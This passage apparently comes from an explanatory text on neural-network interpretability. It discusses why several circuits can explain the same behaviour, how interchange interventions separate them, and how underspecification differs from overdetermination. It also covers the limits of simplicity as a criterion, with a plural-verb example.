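Three of the four circuits explain the ordinary sentences perfectly. With ten such nodes instead of two, 1,023 of the 1,024 possible circuits would. Deleting nodes one at a time would be even more misleading, because no single deletion changes the verb, so every node looks unnecessary. Only the circuit with both nodes also explains what happens when a node is set to 1 on a singular sentence, which is an interchange intervention with a plural source.

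Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched small networks exhaustively and found the same problem. Many incompatible explanations fitted a single behaviour, and some fitted random networks. Many circuits remained even when they had to be both faithful to the network's behaviour and as small as possible. Interchange interventions didn't always help as much as in the two-node example, since incompatible explanations could have equally high IIA.

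*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two sources of this ambiguity. Underspecification occurs when the data are too limited to distinguish between explanations, as when many different probes fit the same labels. The paper's remedy is to allow fewer explanations, for example by limiting the probe's capacity. Overdetermination occurs when the network itself has several mechanisms that are each enough to produce the behaviour, like A and B. The remedy is to test the network in more ways, usually with more targeted interventions.

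The remedies overlap more than this suggests. Asking more questions also helps with underspecification, because an extra question can rule out an explanation that had fit perfectly but can never restore one that has been ruled out. In a large network, the right question is hard to find because a backup mechanism may be active only in some contexts. If no available test separates the candidates, the paper recommends reporting all of them. For the ordinary sentences, that would mean reporting "A, B or both".

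### Explanatory virtues

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the one that is simpler or has some other virtue. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) have developed such criteria for interpretability. These criteria can narrow down the candidates, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that they can't choose between A and B. Swapping the two nodes leaves the network unchanged, so any criterion that treats the nodes alike must rank the two circuits equally.

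Preferring simpler circuits is also somewhat misleading in this case, because it favours the two circuits with one node each, and only the circuit with both nodes passes the intervention tests.

Labels for a direction usually lack this symmetry, so we can use virtues such as simplicity to choose between them. "Plural" is simpler than "plural or looks plural", which is a reason to try it first. But "ends in s" is about as simple as "plural", so choosing between those two requires testing a word such as "children", which is plural but doesn't end in s.
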